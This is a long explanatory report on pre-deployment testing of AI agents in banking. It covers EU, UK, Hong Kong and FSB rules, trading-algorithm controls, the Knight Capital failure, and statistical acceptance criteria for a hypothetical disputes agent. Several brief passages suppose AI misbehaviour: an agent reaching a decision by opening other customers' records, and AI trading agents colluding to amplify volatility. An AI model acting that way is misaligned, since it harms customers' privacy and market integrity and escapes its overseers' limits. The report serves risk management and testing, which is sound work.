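The EU's AI Act requires testing before use for the systems it classes as high-risk. In finance these are mainly systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the credit category, and neither category covers lending to companies or motor insurance.

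The disputes agent is not high-risk under the EU AI Act, even though it moves money without approval. A machine-learning credit score is high-risk even if it only advises a loan officer, because the Act classifies these systems by what they assess, not by how much they can do alone. Adding a small feature can therefore change an agent's classification. If the bank let the agent offer an overdraft to customers waiting for a refund, and the agent judged whether each could repay it, the bank would have a high-risk system.

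These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and insurance, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

The main rule on testing is in Article 9 of the EU AI Act. The provider, roughly the organisation that builds the system, must test it before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A metric is what the tester measures, and a probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often a result may occur. The Act specifies neither, so the provider chooses them and must be able to defend the choice.

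Suppose a lender decides that its system may refuse at most 5% of applicants who would have repaid. It tests the system on 200 past borrowers who did repay, and the system refuses 7 of them, or 3.5%. That looks like a pass. With so few cases, however, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the lender tested 2,000 such borrowers and the system refused 70, the rate would again be 3.5%, but the upper limit would fall to about 4.4%. Only the second test gives good evidence that the system meets the threshold. (Both tests leave out people whom the lender turned down in the past, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.)

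The lender has to define the threshold beforehand, so it cannot decide after a disappointing result that 8% was acceptable. Article 9 also lets firms that already have risk management duties under other EU law combine the new work with their existing procedures. A bank can therefore add these tests to its normal validation process.

The provider must carry out the Article 9 tests, so a bank needs to know whether it is the provider. If a bank buys a finished credit-scoring system and uses it as the vendor intended, the vendor is the provider and the bank is only a deployer. The bank must still follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. For the credit and insurance uses, it must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use.

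A bank that builds a credit system for its own use, under its own name, is a provider. A bank can also become a provider by putting its name on a high-risk system already on the market, by substantially modifying such a system, or by giving another system a new, high-risk purpose. The last case matters most for agents. If a bank uses a general assistant that its developer did not intend for lending to assess loan applicants, the bank takes on the provider's duties, including the tests, although it knows far less than the developer about how the model works.

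For these financial uses, providers assess their own systems and sign a declaration that they comply, without needing an outside body's approval. A provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This gives Article 9 stronger enforcement than Singapore's Guidelines have. Other EU laws set testing rules for trading algorithms and require some financial firms to undergo penetration tests that imitate real attackers.

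### The United Kingdom and Hong Kong

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. Its supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Other firms may use it as a guide.

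The five principles in SS1/23 cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk when a model falls short. The PRA expects developers to show by testing that a model works as intended. Validators independent of the developers then challenge both the model and how the bank uses it. A bank that uses a vendor's model still has to validate its own use of it.

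The PRA's SS1/23 is much like the guidance that the US agencies withdrew in April 2026, but it covers more. The PRA counts a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, so an agent that gives its decisions in words can count as one. Unlike the new US guidance, SS1/23 does not exclude generative or agentic AI. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying some of the same controls to complex rule-based software that has a material effect on business decisions. The disputes bank would therefore find it hard to argue to the PRA that its agent needed no independent validation.

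The PRA also expects a senior manager to take responsibility for the bank's whole model risk framework. This manager need not approve each model, but would have to explain to the PRA why the bank let a poorly tested agent go live.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which deals with how firms treat customers and markets, has said it does not plan rules specific to AI. It runs a programme in which firms can try out AI systems with its support. Its existing Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and, where appropriate, to test communications before sending them. The disputes agent's refusal letters would be an obvious case for testing, and the bank could ask a sample of customers whether they understand why it refused the claim and how to complain.

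Payment law also sets deadlines that a bank can test an agent against. A UK bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it reasonably suspects fraud by the customer and reports this to the authorities. In the United States, Regulation E allows ten business days for an investigation. An agent that comfortably met the US deadline in testing could miss the UK one in a large share of cases.

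In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' approach to AI as "wait and see" and called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The same month, the FCA opened a review of AI in retail finance, including agents that act for consumers. The committee is right about testing, because a bank can read the Consumer Duty closely and still not know how many wrongful refusals would count as a poor outcome. But an advantage of the FCA's approach is that the duty already covers the disputes agent, which is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses.

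Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses in its November 2024 circular on generative AI language models. For these uses, it expects firms to validate the model, have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client, and test whether the output holds up when users word their prompts differently. It also wants firms to test the system end to end, including any filters and document searches around the model. The human check suits AI that assists staff, but a firm that wanted an agent to advise clients directly would struggle to meet this expectation.

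### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from major economies, but it cannot bind firms. In June 2026 the FSB (2026) published 12 proposed sound practices for adopting AI and "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* reports that the FSB did not intend the practices as a new international standard. They may still shape national rules, since many of the authorities that write those rules are FSB members.

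The first four practices cover governance across the organisation. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), they should inform a firm's decision on whether to adopt an AI technology, and at what scale. At the disputes bank, the board would have to decide how much authority over customers' money it was willing to give any agent before the disputes team asked for $500 per case.

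Practices five to ten cover a system's development and use. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists their subjects: how firms rate the importance and risk of each use, choose a model, manage its data, explain its results, keep its performance up to standard and have people oversee it. The last two practices cover cyber, technology and third-party risks. Within these practices, the FSB addresses performance thresholds, testing agents during development, red-teaming and limits on the payments that agents can make.

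The disputes bank would need both a threshold for how often the agent may be wrong and the $500 payment limit, which caps the cost of each wrongful credit.

IMDA asked the FSB to expand its June text to cover testing whole workflows and several agents together, and to treat gradual roll-out as a form of human oversight. It also suggested "taint tracing", which means mapping every route untrusted data could take through a system. In the disputes agent, for example, a merchant's uploaded letter is untrusted. If tracing shows that the letter's text can reach the tool that posts credits, the bank knows to attack that route in its tests.

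The FSB took comments until 22 July and published them in August. In October it went further on human oversight, calling for risk-based approval triggers. The $500 limit is an example of such a trigger, but the FSB leaves firms and their supervisors to set the level.

### How the instruments compare

The table covers what each authority looks for before a system such as an AI agent goes live. The US framework is there for comparison.

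| Instrument | Legal force | Evidence before go-live | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS Guidelines, Singapore | Supervisory expectations; MAS may count departures against a firm. Testing controls apply by October 2028 | Proportionate testing, reproducible results, independent and security reviews (as drafted in 2025) | The firm, with its board and senior management overseeing AI risk |
| MindForge and guardrails handbooks, SAFR, Singapore | Voluntary | Practical methods and case studies; for SAFR, checks on each action before the agent carries it out | The firm decides |
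| AI Act, European Union | Binding law with fines; high-risk duties for credit and insurance apply from December 2027 | Tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance; a rights assessment by deployers | The provider declares that its own system complies |
| SS1/23, United Kingdom | Supervisory expectations for the banks and investment firms it covers | Development testing and independent validation, including of vendor models | The firm, with a senior manager responsible for the model risk framework |
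| FCA rules, United Kingdom | Binding, but not specific to AI | No set list; the firm must be able to show good customer outcomes | The firm, whose senior managers are accountable |
| Securities and Futures Commission circular, Hong Kong | Supervisory expectations for licensed firms | For high-risk uses, validation, end-to-end tests and tests with reworded prompts | The firm, under senior management oversight |
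| FSB sound practices (June 2026 text) | None | Performance thresholds, testing during development, red-teaming | The firm; the FSB addresses boards and senior managers |
| OCC framework, United States | None for banks; it guides examiners | Testing and validation that suit the use, and evidence that controls work | Whoever holds approval authority in the bank |

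## Trading algorithms, the precedent with binding test rules

Supervisors mostly let banks choose how to test their AI agents. In the European Union, however, a binding regulation has prescribed since 2018 how trading firms test, release and stop algorithms that place orders without a person approving each one. The United States relies mainly on limits that brokers must apply to orders before they reach the market. An AI agent that trades must meet these rules like any other trading algorithm. A bank with a different kind of agent, such as the disputes agent, can borrow from the rules, though some parts apply much better than others.

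### What the EU requires before an algorithm trades

The EU's rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which lawyers call RTS 6. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets.

MiFID II applies once a program determines any part of an order beyond where to send it, such as the price, timing or quantity. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which works to align national supervisors, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that this holds even if a trader has to approve each order, because the program has still set the order's terms. The rules don't cover a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided no algorithm executes the order.

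Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set out how it develops and tests such systems. Its methods must ensure that the algorithm behaves only as intended, complies with the trading venue's rules, keeps working in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the deployment and any substantial update.

One required test is conformance testing, in which the firm checks that its algorithm properly processes data from the exchange or other venue and interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic, which pairs buyers with sellers. An algorithm that mistook a completed purchase for a rejected one, for example, might buy the same shares again. The firm has to repeat the test if the venue materially changes its systems.

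Firms must test their algorithms for unintended behaviour and under stressed market conditions. They must do this in an environment separate from production, the live system with its order routing, market data and risk controls. A firm may use a venue's or vendor's test environment, but it remains fully responsible for the testing.

The firm must also set limits in advance for the algorithm's release, covering the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses. The European Commission wants cautious limits and closer monitoring during the release, even if the algorithm has already run successfully on another venue. It leaves the figures to the firm, which might start with ten stocks on one exchange and a maximum order of €5,000.

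### What the EU requires once it is trading

Each order has to pass automatic checks before it reaches the venue. RTS 6 requires:

- price collars, which block orders priced outside a set range;
- maximum values and volumes for orders;
- a maximum number of messages to the venue;
- a throttle that disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on.

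ESMA expects firms to apply these limits as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override alone, and recommends lower warning thresholds as well.

Once a year, the firm must validate its algorithms and controls and test whether they can withstand heavy traffic. The stress test uses twice the firm's highest message and trading volumes from the previous six months. ESMA accepts that the full cycle from creating an order to processing the trade is harder to simulate, and asks for reasonable assurance there.

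While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor it, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, though it cannot reverse completed trades. To cancel orders selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one.

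A designated person must review every material change before it goes live, in more depth for larger changes. The firm must record what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it. ESMA says new tests may be needed when, for example, a firm uses a different data provider, trades in a new market, alters the kill switch logic or retrains a machine-learning component. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

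That warning is part of ESMA's guidance on AI, issued in February 2026 as a non-binding briefing that does not change the text of RTS 6. ESMA acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II specifically addresses AI. It recommends that supervisors check how firms account for AI in their annual validation, and expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The AI Act does not currently treat algorithmic trading as high-risk, so RTS 6 remains the main source of test requirements for an AI trading agent in the EU.

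The United Kingdom kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of ten trading firms, which introduced no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of the firms understood their obligations well, but that the FCA found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse. The FCA found these shortcomings more than seven years after detailed rules took effect, so a supervisor could not assume that firms were carrying out the tests properly.

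### The market access rule in the United States

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, whether a person or a program creates the orders.

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate another order. It does not list tests for algorithms. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it cannot simply rely on a client's assurance that the client's algorithm is safe.

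The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule. The SEC estimates that about 500 brokers each spend about 160 hours a year on compliance, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*.

The American approach has a practical advantage, because a limit at the point where orders leave the firm works whichever program is at fault, even one nobody thought to test. But the limit has to be in the right place and connected to the system that sends the orders. Knight Capital, a large American broker, met neither condition in August 2012.

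### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders that would start on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code for its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg.

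Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and did not test afterwards whether Power Peg still worked.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work.

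On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of unwanted short positions, on which it lost more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

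Staff could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Later, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

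Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Which control would have caught the error

More testing of the new code probably wouldn't have helped, because that code worked. The fault came from a difference between the system Knight meant to deploy and the one it ran, which a test in a separate environment could easily have missed. The staged installation didn't reveal it either, apparently because orders using the flag began only on 1 August.

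The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the event. It also found that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter, and that properly monitoring the emails could have prevented the losses. All three measures would have addressed this particular fault.

A control between the router and the market would have protected Knight against many other faults as well. It could have compared the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, or blocked new orders once the firm reached a capital threshold. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the stray positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

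A cap on order size would probably have done little, since the average trade was only about 100 shares and the damage came from repeated orders. ESMA now expects firms to check the cumulative value or volume of the smaller orders against the original order to catch loops of this kind.

The annual certification did not help either. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of certifying that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Correct wording would have made little difference, because the reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

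### What carries over to AI agents

Trading controls on amounts and repetition apply to AI agents almost unchanged. The disputes agent's $500 limit, like a maximum order value, checks each transaction separately. If the agent lost track of a case and credited the customer $400 ten times, every credit would pass. The bank therefore also needs a limit of one credit per dispute and a limit on total credits. If the agent normally pays out $80,000 a day, the payment system could stop it at $120,000, well below the $1 million that the $500 limit alone would allow.

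The rules on changes also carry over well, because a new release of the bank's rented model resembles the retraining of a trading algorithm. ESMA expects firms to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the provider's consent. The bank should likewise be able to stop its agent even when it cannot reach the model's developer. Knight's failure to update one server is a good reason to check that the model version, instructions and permissions in production are the ones the bank tested.

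Limits are harder to apply to actions that have no price or size. A program can compare each field of an order, such as the instrument, the price or the quantity, with a limit. But the disputes agent also writes to customers, and a collar would not stop it from wrongly telling a customer that the deadline for a claim has passed. Another language model or an employee could check each letter, but both can make mistakes, so the bank would have to test the checker as well.

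The bank can narrow this gap by giving the agent fewer choices. If the agent could only credit, refuse or refer a case, and had to pick from twenty approved letters, the bank could check the wording of each letter in advance. It would still have to test whether the agent picked the right letter. Customers with unusual cases might also get less helpful answers, and helping those customers is part of the reason for using a language model.

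The agent's inputs cause a similar problem. A trading algorithm usually receives data in a format the venue defines, so a firm can test it against that format, but customers can send an agent any text or document. Doubling the number of messages would show whether the disputes agent can cope with a busy day, but not what it does with a misleading receipt. Stress tests for AI agents therefore have to vary the content of messages as well as their number.

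Some AI trading systems raise the same difficulty because they read news or other text before a conventional algorithm places the orders. ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of signals from generative AI when setting order limits. These limits can contain the loss if a system misreads a news story, but they don't prevent the misreading.

Even in trading, order limits do not prevent some harms. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that autonomous AI trading agents could collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Each agent's orders could be normal in price and size but still harm the market in combination. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering emergency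 stops. These would limit a sudden fall in prices but would do less about slow, undetected collusion.

People in the industry are also cautious. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. In *AI's Next Flash Crash?* (2026), Dempster, a director at the broker TradeStation, argues that brokers should update their control frameworks before the market forces them to. The traders and Dempster have an interest in the outcome, but the existing rules do leave gaps to worry about.

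The bank with the disputes agent may also take longer to notice a failure. Knight could see unwanted positions within minutes, so an alert within five seconds and a kill function suit that kind of failure. Wrongful refusals can take weeks to surface. If a fault makes the agent refuse 40 valid claims a day and the first complaints arrive after three weeks, it will have refused 840 valid claims by then, and stopping it won't help those customers.

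The bank would have to look for such errors itself. If the agent refuses 800 claims a day, including those 40, and staff reassess a random 60 of the refusals, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one wrong refusal on the first day. They also have to recognise it as wrong, which takes more judgement than comparing an order with a price limit.

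## Setting the risk tier and the acceptance criteria

The bank has to decide how much testing the disputes agent needs and which results would be good enough. Supervisors leave both decisions to the bank, which writes them down before testing starts, when it has no results to defend.

### Placing a use in a risk tier

The bank considers how much harm a failure could do, whether it could reverse that harm, how much the agent does without approval and how broad its permissions are. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) likewise tells banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates factors that make a failure worse, such as irreversible actions, from those that make it more likely, such as the agent's freedom to choose every step. This distinction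 helps a firm choose controls. For the disputes agent, a fixed procedure should reduce the number of errors, while a lower credit limit would reduce the loss from each wrongful credit.

Under the bank's rule, a use is high tier if the agent can affect a customer's money or rights without approval. It is medium tier if the agent influences a decision about either but an employee makes it, and low tier otherwise. The use then moves up a tier if the bank could not reverse the harm, or if the agent's permissions reach well beyond its task. For example, an agent that only drafts internal notes would normally be low tier, but would move to medium if its login gave access to every customer's records. Averaging scores for consequence, autonomy, reversibility and permissions would be riskier, because three harmless scores could hide one very bad one.

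The disputes agent belongs in the high tier, even with its $500 limit, because it credits and refuses claims by itself. According to Baker McKenzie, MAS's 2025 draft asked firms to rate a use both before and after controls. The rating before controls is the better guide to how much testing a use needs. If the bank lowered the agent's tier because of the limit, it might never properly test whether the payment system enforces the limit. The rating after controls becomes useful once test results show how well the controls work.

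| Tier | Example at the bank | Testing before go-live | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An agent summarises closed disputes for internal reports | The team checks about 100 typical cases | The team's manager |
| Medium | An agent recommends a decision and an employee makes it | Functional tests, stress tests, basic red-teaming and shadow running; independent validators review the results | The head of the department, if the validators agree |
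| High | The disputes agent credits and refuses claims | The same tests with samples large enough to reveal rare failures, red-teaming by people outside the project and a limited live trial; the validators also run their own tests | A senior executive outside the department, if the validators agree |

A firm can also assign different tiers to different actions by the same agent. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, on its own, and a reviewer regularly audits a selection of them. In the middle 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

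Dayos put password resets and access requests in its lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. A bank should be more careful, since cancelling a password does not get back any records that a fraudster has already copied.

A tier can also go out of date. The Oxford research group AIGI (2025) recommends classifying AI systems at defined points throughout their life cycle. If the bank let the disputes-summary agent suggest refunds, the agent would no longer belong in the low tier, even if its model stayed the same.

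### Hard stops and measured rates

"The agent handles disputes accurately" doesn't work as an acceptance criterion because it doesn't specify which test result would prove it false. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends measurable criteria for correctness, safety and compliance, applied to the steps an agent takes or to its results over many runs rather than to a single output.

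Some hard stops, the criteria that block go-live on their own, should cover the steps an agent takes to reach a decision. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) warns that an agent can create vulnerabilities by taking an unexpected step towards its assigned goal. For example, the disputes agent might reach the right decision after looking through other customers' records to find out whether a merchant often fails to deliver.

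A hard stop is often something the agent must never do. Testers can establish that a fixed rule will prevent it, such as the payment system's refusal of a $501 credit, but for letters that the language model writes, they can report only that they found no forbidden letter among those they read. The bank should therefore enforce as many hard stops as it can in the payment system and the database. IMDA also prefers limits that software enforces to limits in the agent's instructions.

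Most of the agent's judgements need a measured error rate instead, and the bank has to say which cases that rate covers. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets its limit on errors among the answers the AI releases without human review. If the disputes agent passed half its 2,000 daily cases to staff and got 20 of the rest wrong, its error rate would be 1% of all cases but 2% of the cases it decided. The bank should use the second figure, because the agent could lower the first by referring more cases to staff.

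The measured rate also needs a confidence bound, because a test covers only a sample. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, passes an agent only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its pass rate reaches the threshold. In one example, the threshold is 85% and the lower end is 78.9%, so the verdict is "inconclusive", meaning that the agent may be good enough but the test has not shown it. At the disputes bank, the agent would not go live yet if the result were inconclusive.

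### Whether "no worse than our staff" is good enough

Staff make mistakes too, and a bank that demands perfection from its agent might keep a worse process running for years. Comparing the agent with staff can therefore be a reasonable criterion, provided the bank measures both on the same claims. Many banks know how many disputes their staff close but not how many of those decisions are wrong.

Suppose staff wrongly refuse 3% of valid claims, and the bank will accept an agent whose rate is at most one percentage point higher. The bank needs about 6,300 valid claims, each decided by both staff and the agent, to show with 95% confidence that the agent is within this limit and to give an agent as accurate as staff a 95% chance of passing. Experts can concentrate on the claims where the agent and staff disagreed, because the others don't affect the difference between the two error rates. The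 experts will then miss errors that both make, for example because both follow the same mistaken policy.

The main objection is that an agent's errors are correlated. Eighty employees who each handle 25 cases a day will make different mistakes, and colleagues may notice some of them. An agent can make the same mistake in every case of the same kind. Suppose an agent refuses 3% of valid claims overall, the same as the staff, but only 1% of valid claims for physical goods. If digital purchases, such as games and online courses, make up 5% of valid claims, it must be refusing 41% of those.

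The agent's errors also accumulate faster. An employee who misreads a new rule affects some of 25 cases a day until someone corrects them, while the agent applies its misreading to every relevant case among 2,000. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC warns that AI's speed and opacity may also make it harder to detect when a bank is breaking a rule.

One advantage of correlated errors is that once the bank finds one, it can search for every affected case and correct the agent's instructions the same day, whereas retraining eighty people takes weeks. Human errors can also be correlated, since staff learn from the same manual. The bank can therefore still compare the agent with staff despite the objection, but an equal average error rate is not enough. The bank should also limit the error rate for each main type of claim and cap the total the agent can credit in a day.

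A bank cannot excuse an agent's breach of the law by showing that its staff do no better. If staff miss the Regulation E deadline in 2% of cases, the bank has a problem to fix, and it has the same problem if an agent misses the deadline just as often.

### How many cases a rate needs

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses the exact formula to show that a short clean record establishes little, since the upper bound after ten runs without a failure is still 25.9%.

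To show that the disputes agent fails in less than 0.1% of cases, the bank therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 4,740 cases, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300.

Larger tests can be worth running because an agent that meets the limit may still fail a test by chance. An agent that fails in 0.02% of cases, a fifth of the limit, has about a 45% chance of failing a 3,000-case test that allows no failures. If the test has 4,740 cases and allows one failure, that chance drops to about 25%.

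The bank has to choose between these plans before it starts testing. If it ran 3,000 cases and extended the test to 4,740 only after finding one failure, an agent with a failure rate exactly at the 0.1% limit would pass nearly 8% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about agents that modify themselves, allows extra cases only if the tester planned them in advance or uses a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

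An agent that passes such a test can still produce many failures. At 2,000 cases a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means two failures a day, or about 730 a year. The bank might accept that many clumsy letters, but it would have to restrict which records the agent can open to prevent letters containing another customer's card details.

The conditions of the test matter as much as its size. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a record collected under human review bounds the agent's failure rate with review, but the firm needs to know the rate without it. If employees quietly corrected the agent's drafts during a pilot, a clean record would partly reflect their work.

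The 95% level is a convention, and a firm can instead base its standard on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the system is unsafe. This regulator needs at least 915 cases without a failure to rule out a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 to rule out 0.1% (about three times what the rule of three suggests), and 92,097 to rule out 0.01%. A bank can seldom collect 92,000 realistic disputes with known answers, so for very rare harms it has to rely mostly on limits and monitoring.

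### Why 300 scenarios run ten times are not 3,000 cases

Running a scenario repeatedly shows whether the agent gives the same answer each time. But an agent that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again, so a tenth run adds much less information than a new scenario would. Running 300 scenarios ten times each therefore produces 3,000 results, but much less information than testing 3,000 different scenarios.

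Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how similar the results of those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten runs and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 results carry about as much information as 545 independent cases. If there are no failures, the upper bound is about 0.55%, or 11 failures a day, instead of 0.1%.

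Even 545 may be too high, because if no run fails, the results don't vary and the tester can't estimate ρ from them. The cautious choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count 300 cases, which gives a bound of 1%. Likewise, if a program generated 3,000 scenarios from 30 templates by changing names and amounts, the cautious choice is to count 30 cases, since the agent may treat all versions of a template alike.

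AI developers' reports show how easily the counts become confused. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be treated as a count of independent trials. A reported 0% without the number of cases does not establish that there were no failures.

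### When a sound system fails and a poor one passes

Each added criterion makes a sound system more likely to fail through bad luck. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent criteria has only a 36% chance of passing them all (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). To have a 90% chance of passing all 20, it would need about a 99.5% chance on each. Real criteria usually overlap, which reduces the problem, but a bank should still drop criteria that would not change its decision and use larger samples for the rest.

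Retesting causes the opposite error. If a system that just misses the standard has a 5% chance of passing, and the project team tests ten slightly different versions that all just miss it, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* deals with this by limiting the chance of a false pass across the whole series of tests. One simple way is to divide the 5% by the number of planned attempts. For ten attempts, each version would need about 5,300 clean cases, instead of 3,000, to show a failure rate under 0.1%.

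### What an average loss hides

To decide which failure rates it can tolerate, the bank estimates the expected loss, which is volume times failure rate times severity. If the agent wrongly credits 1% of its 2,000 daily cases and the average wrongful credit is $125, the bank loses 2,000 × 0.01 × $125 = $2,500 a day. It can weigh this loss against the cost of more staff checks. For wrongful refusals, severity has to include what the customer loses, because otherwise the calculation would show no loss from them.

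Suppose the agent also has a fault that occurs on one day in 400, on average, and makes it credit $500 in every case. The bank would lose $1 million on each of those days, so the expected loss is again $2,500 a day. The bank can absorb a steady loss of $2,500 a day, but this fault has about a 60% chance of causing at least one $1 million loss within a year. If the acceptance criterion limited only the expected loss, the two problems would count equally.

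The bank also has no good way of knowing that the chance is one in 400. AIGI advises using quantitative estimates where modelling is possible, and working through scenarios for risks where the error bars are unacceptably large. For the disputes agent, the bank can ask what would happen if every decision went wrong for a day. The $120,000 cap on daily credits would limit the loss, however likely the fault is.

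### How criteria move after testing

By the time testing ends, the bank may have announced a launch date and reassigned some of the disputes staff. If nobody has set the criteria by then, almost any result can look acceptable.

Even after the acceptance criteria are set, a project team can loosen them, often in small steps that sound reasonable. Suppose the bank requires 95% confidence that the agent credits fewer than 3% of invalid claims. In the test, the agent credits 55 of 2,000 invalid claims, or 2.75%. The upper confidence bound is about 3.4%, so the agent fails. The team might argue that 2.75% is below 3% and that the confidence bound is a technicality. It might also remove ten of the failures because the receipts were "unrealistically blurred", or change a hard stop into something to monitor after launch.

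A validator can find evidence of these changes by comparing the date of each criterion with the time of the first test result, and by checking whether anyone excluded cases before or after seeing the agent's answers. A sample of 2,317 cases in a test planned for 2,000 needs an explanation, as does a report of one successful test when the system's logs show six test runs. The bank should also record whether earlier versions failed outright or had inconclusive results, because an inconclusive result may call for a larger test rather than a better agent.

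Sometimes the bank has a good reason to change a criterion, such as a change in the law or an error that experts find in the answer key. The bank should then keep the old version, record who approved the change and why, and test the agent on new cases. The old cases no longer provide an unbiased test, because their results influenced the new criterion.

### The finished criteria sheet

The bank's sheet covers card disputes with credits of up to $500 and places them in the high tier. The head of card disputes and the independent validators agree on version 1 on 2 March, and testing starts on 9 March. The sheet allows one retest, on new cases. This raises the chance of passing an agent that is exactly at one of the limits from 5% to almost 10%, and the validators accept that in writing.

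| Criterion | Type | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system rejects credits above $500 without approval, credits to another account and second credits for one dispute | Hard stop | 1,000 attempts of each kind, sent directly to the payment system | It rejects all of them |
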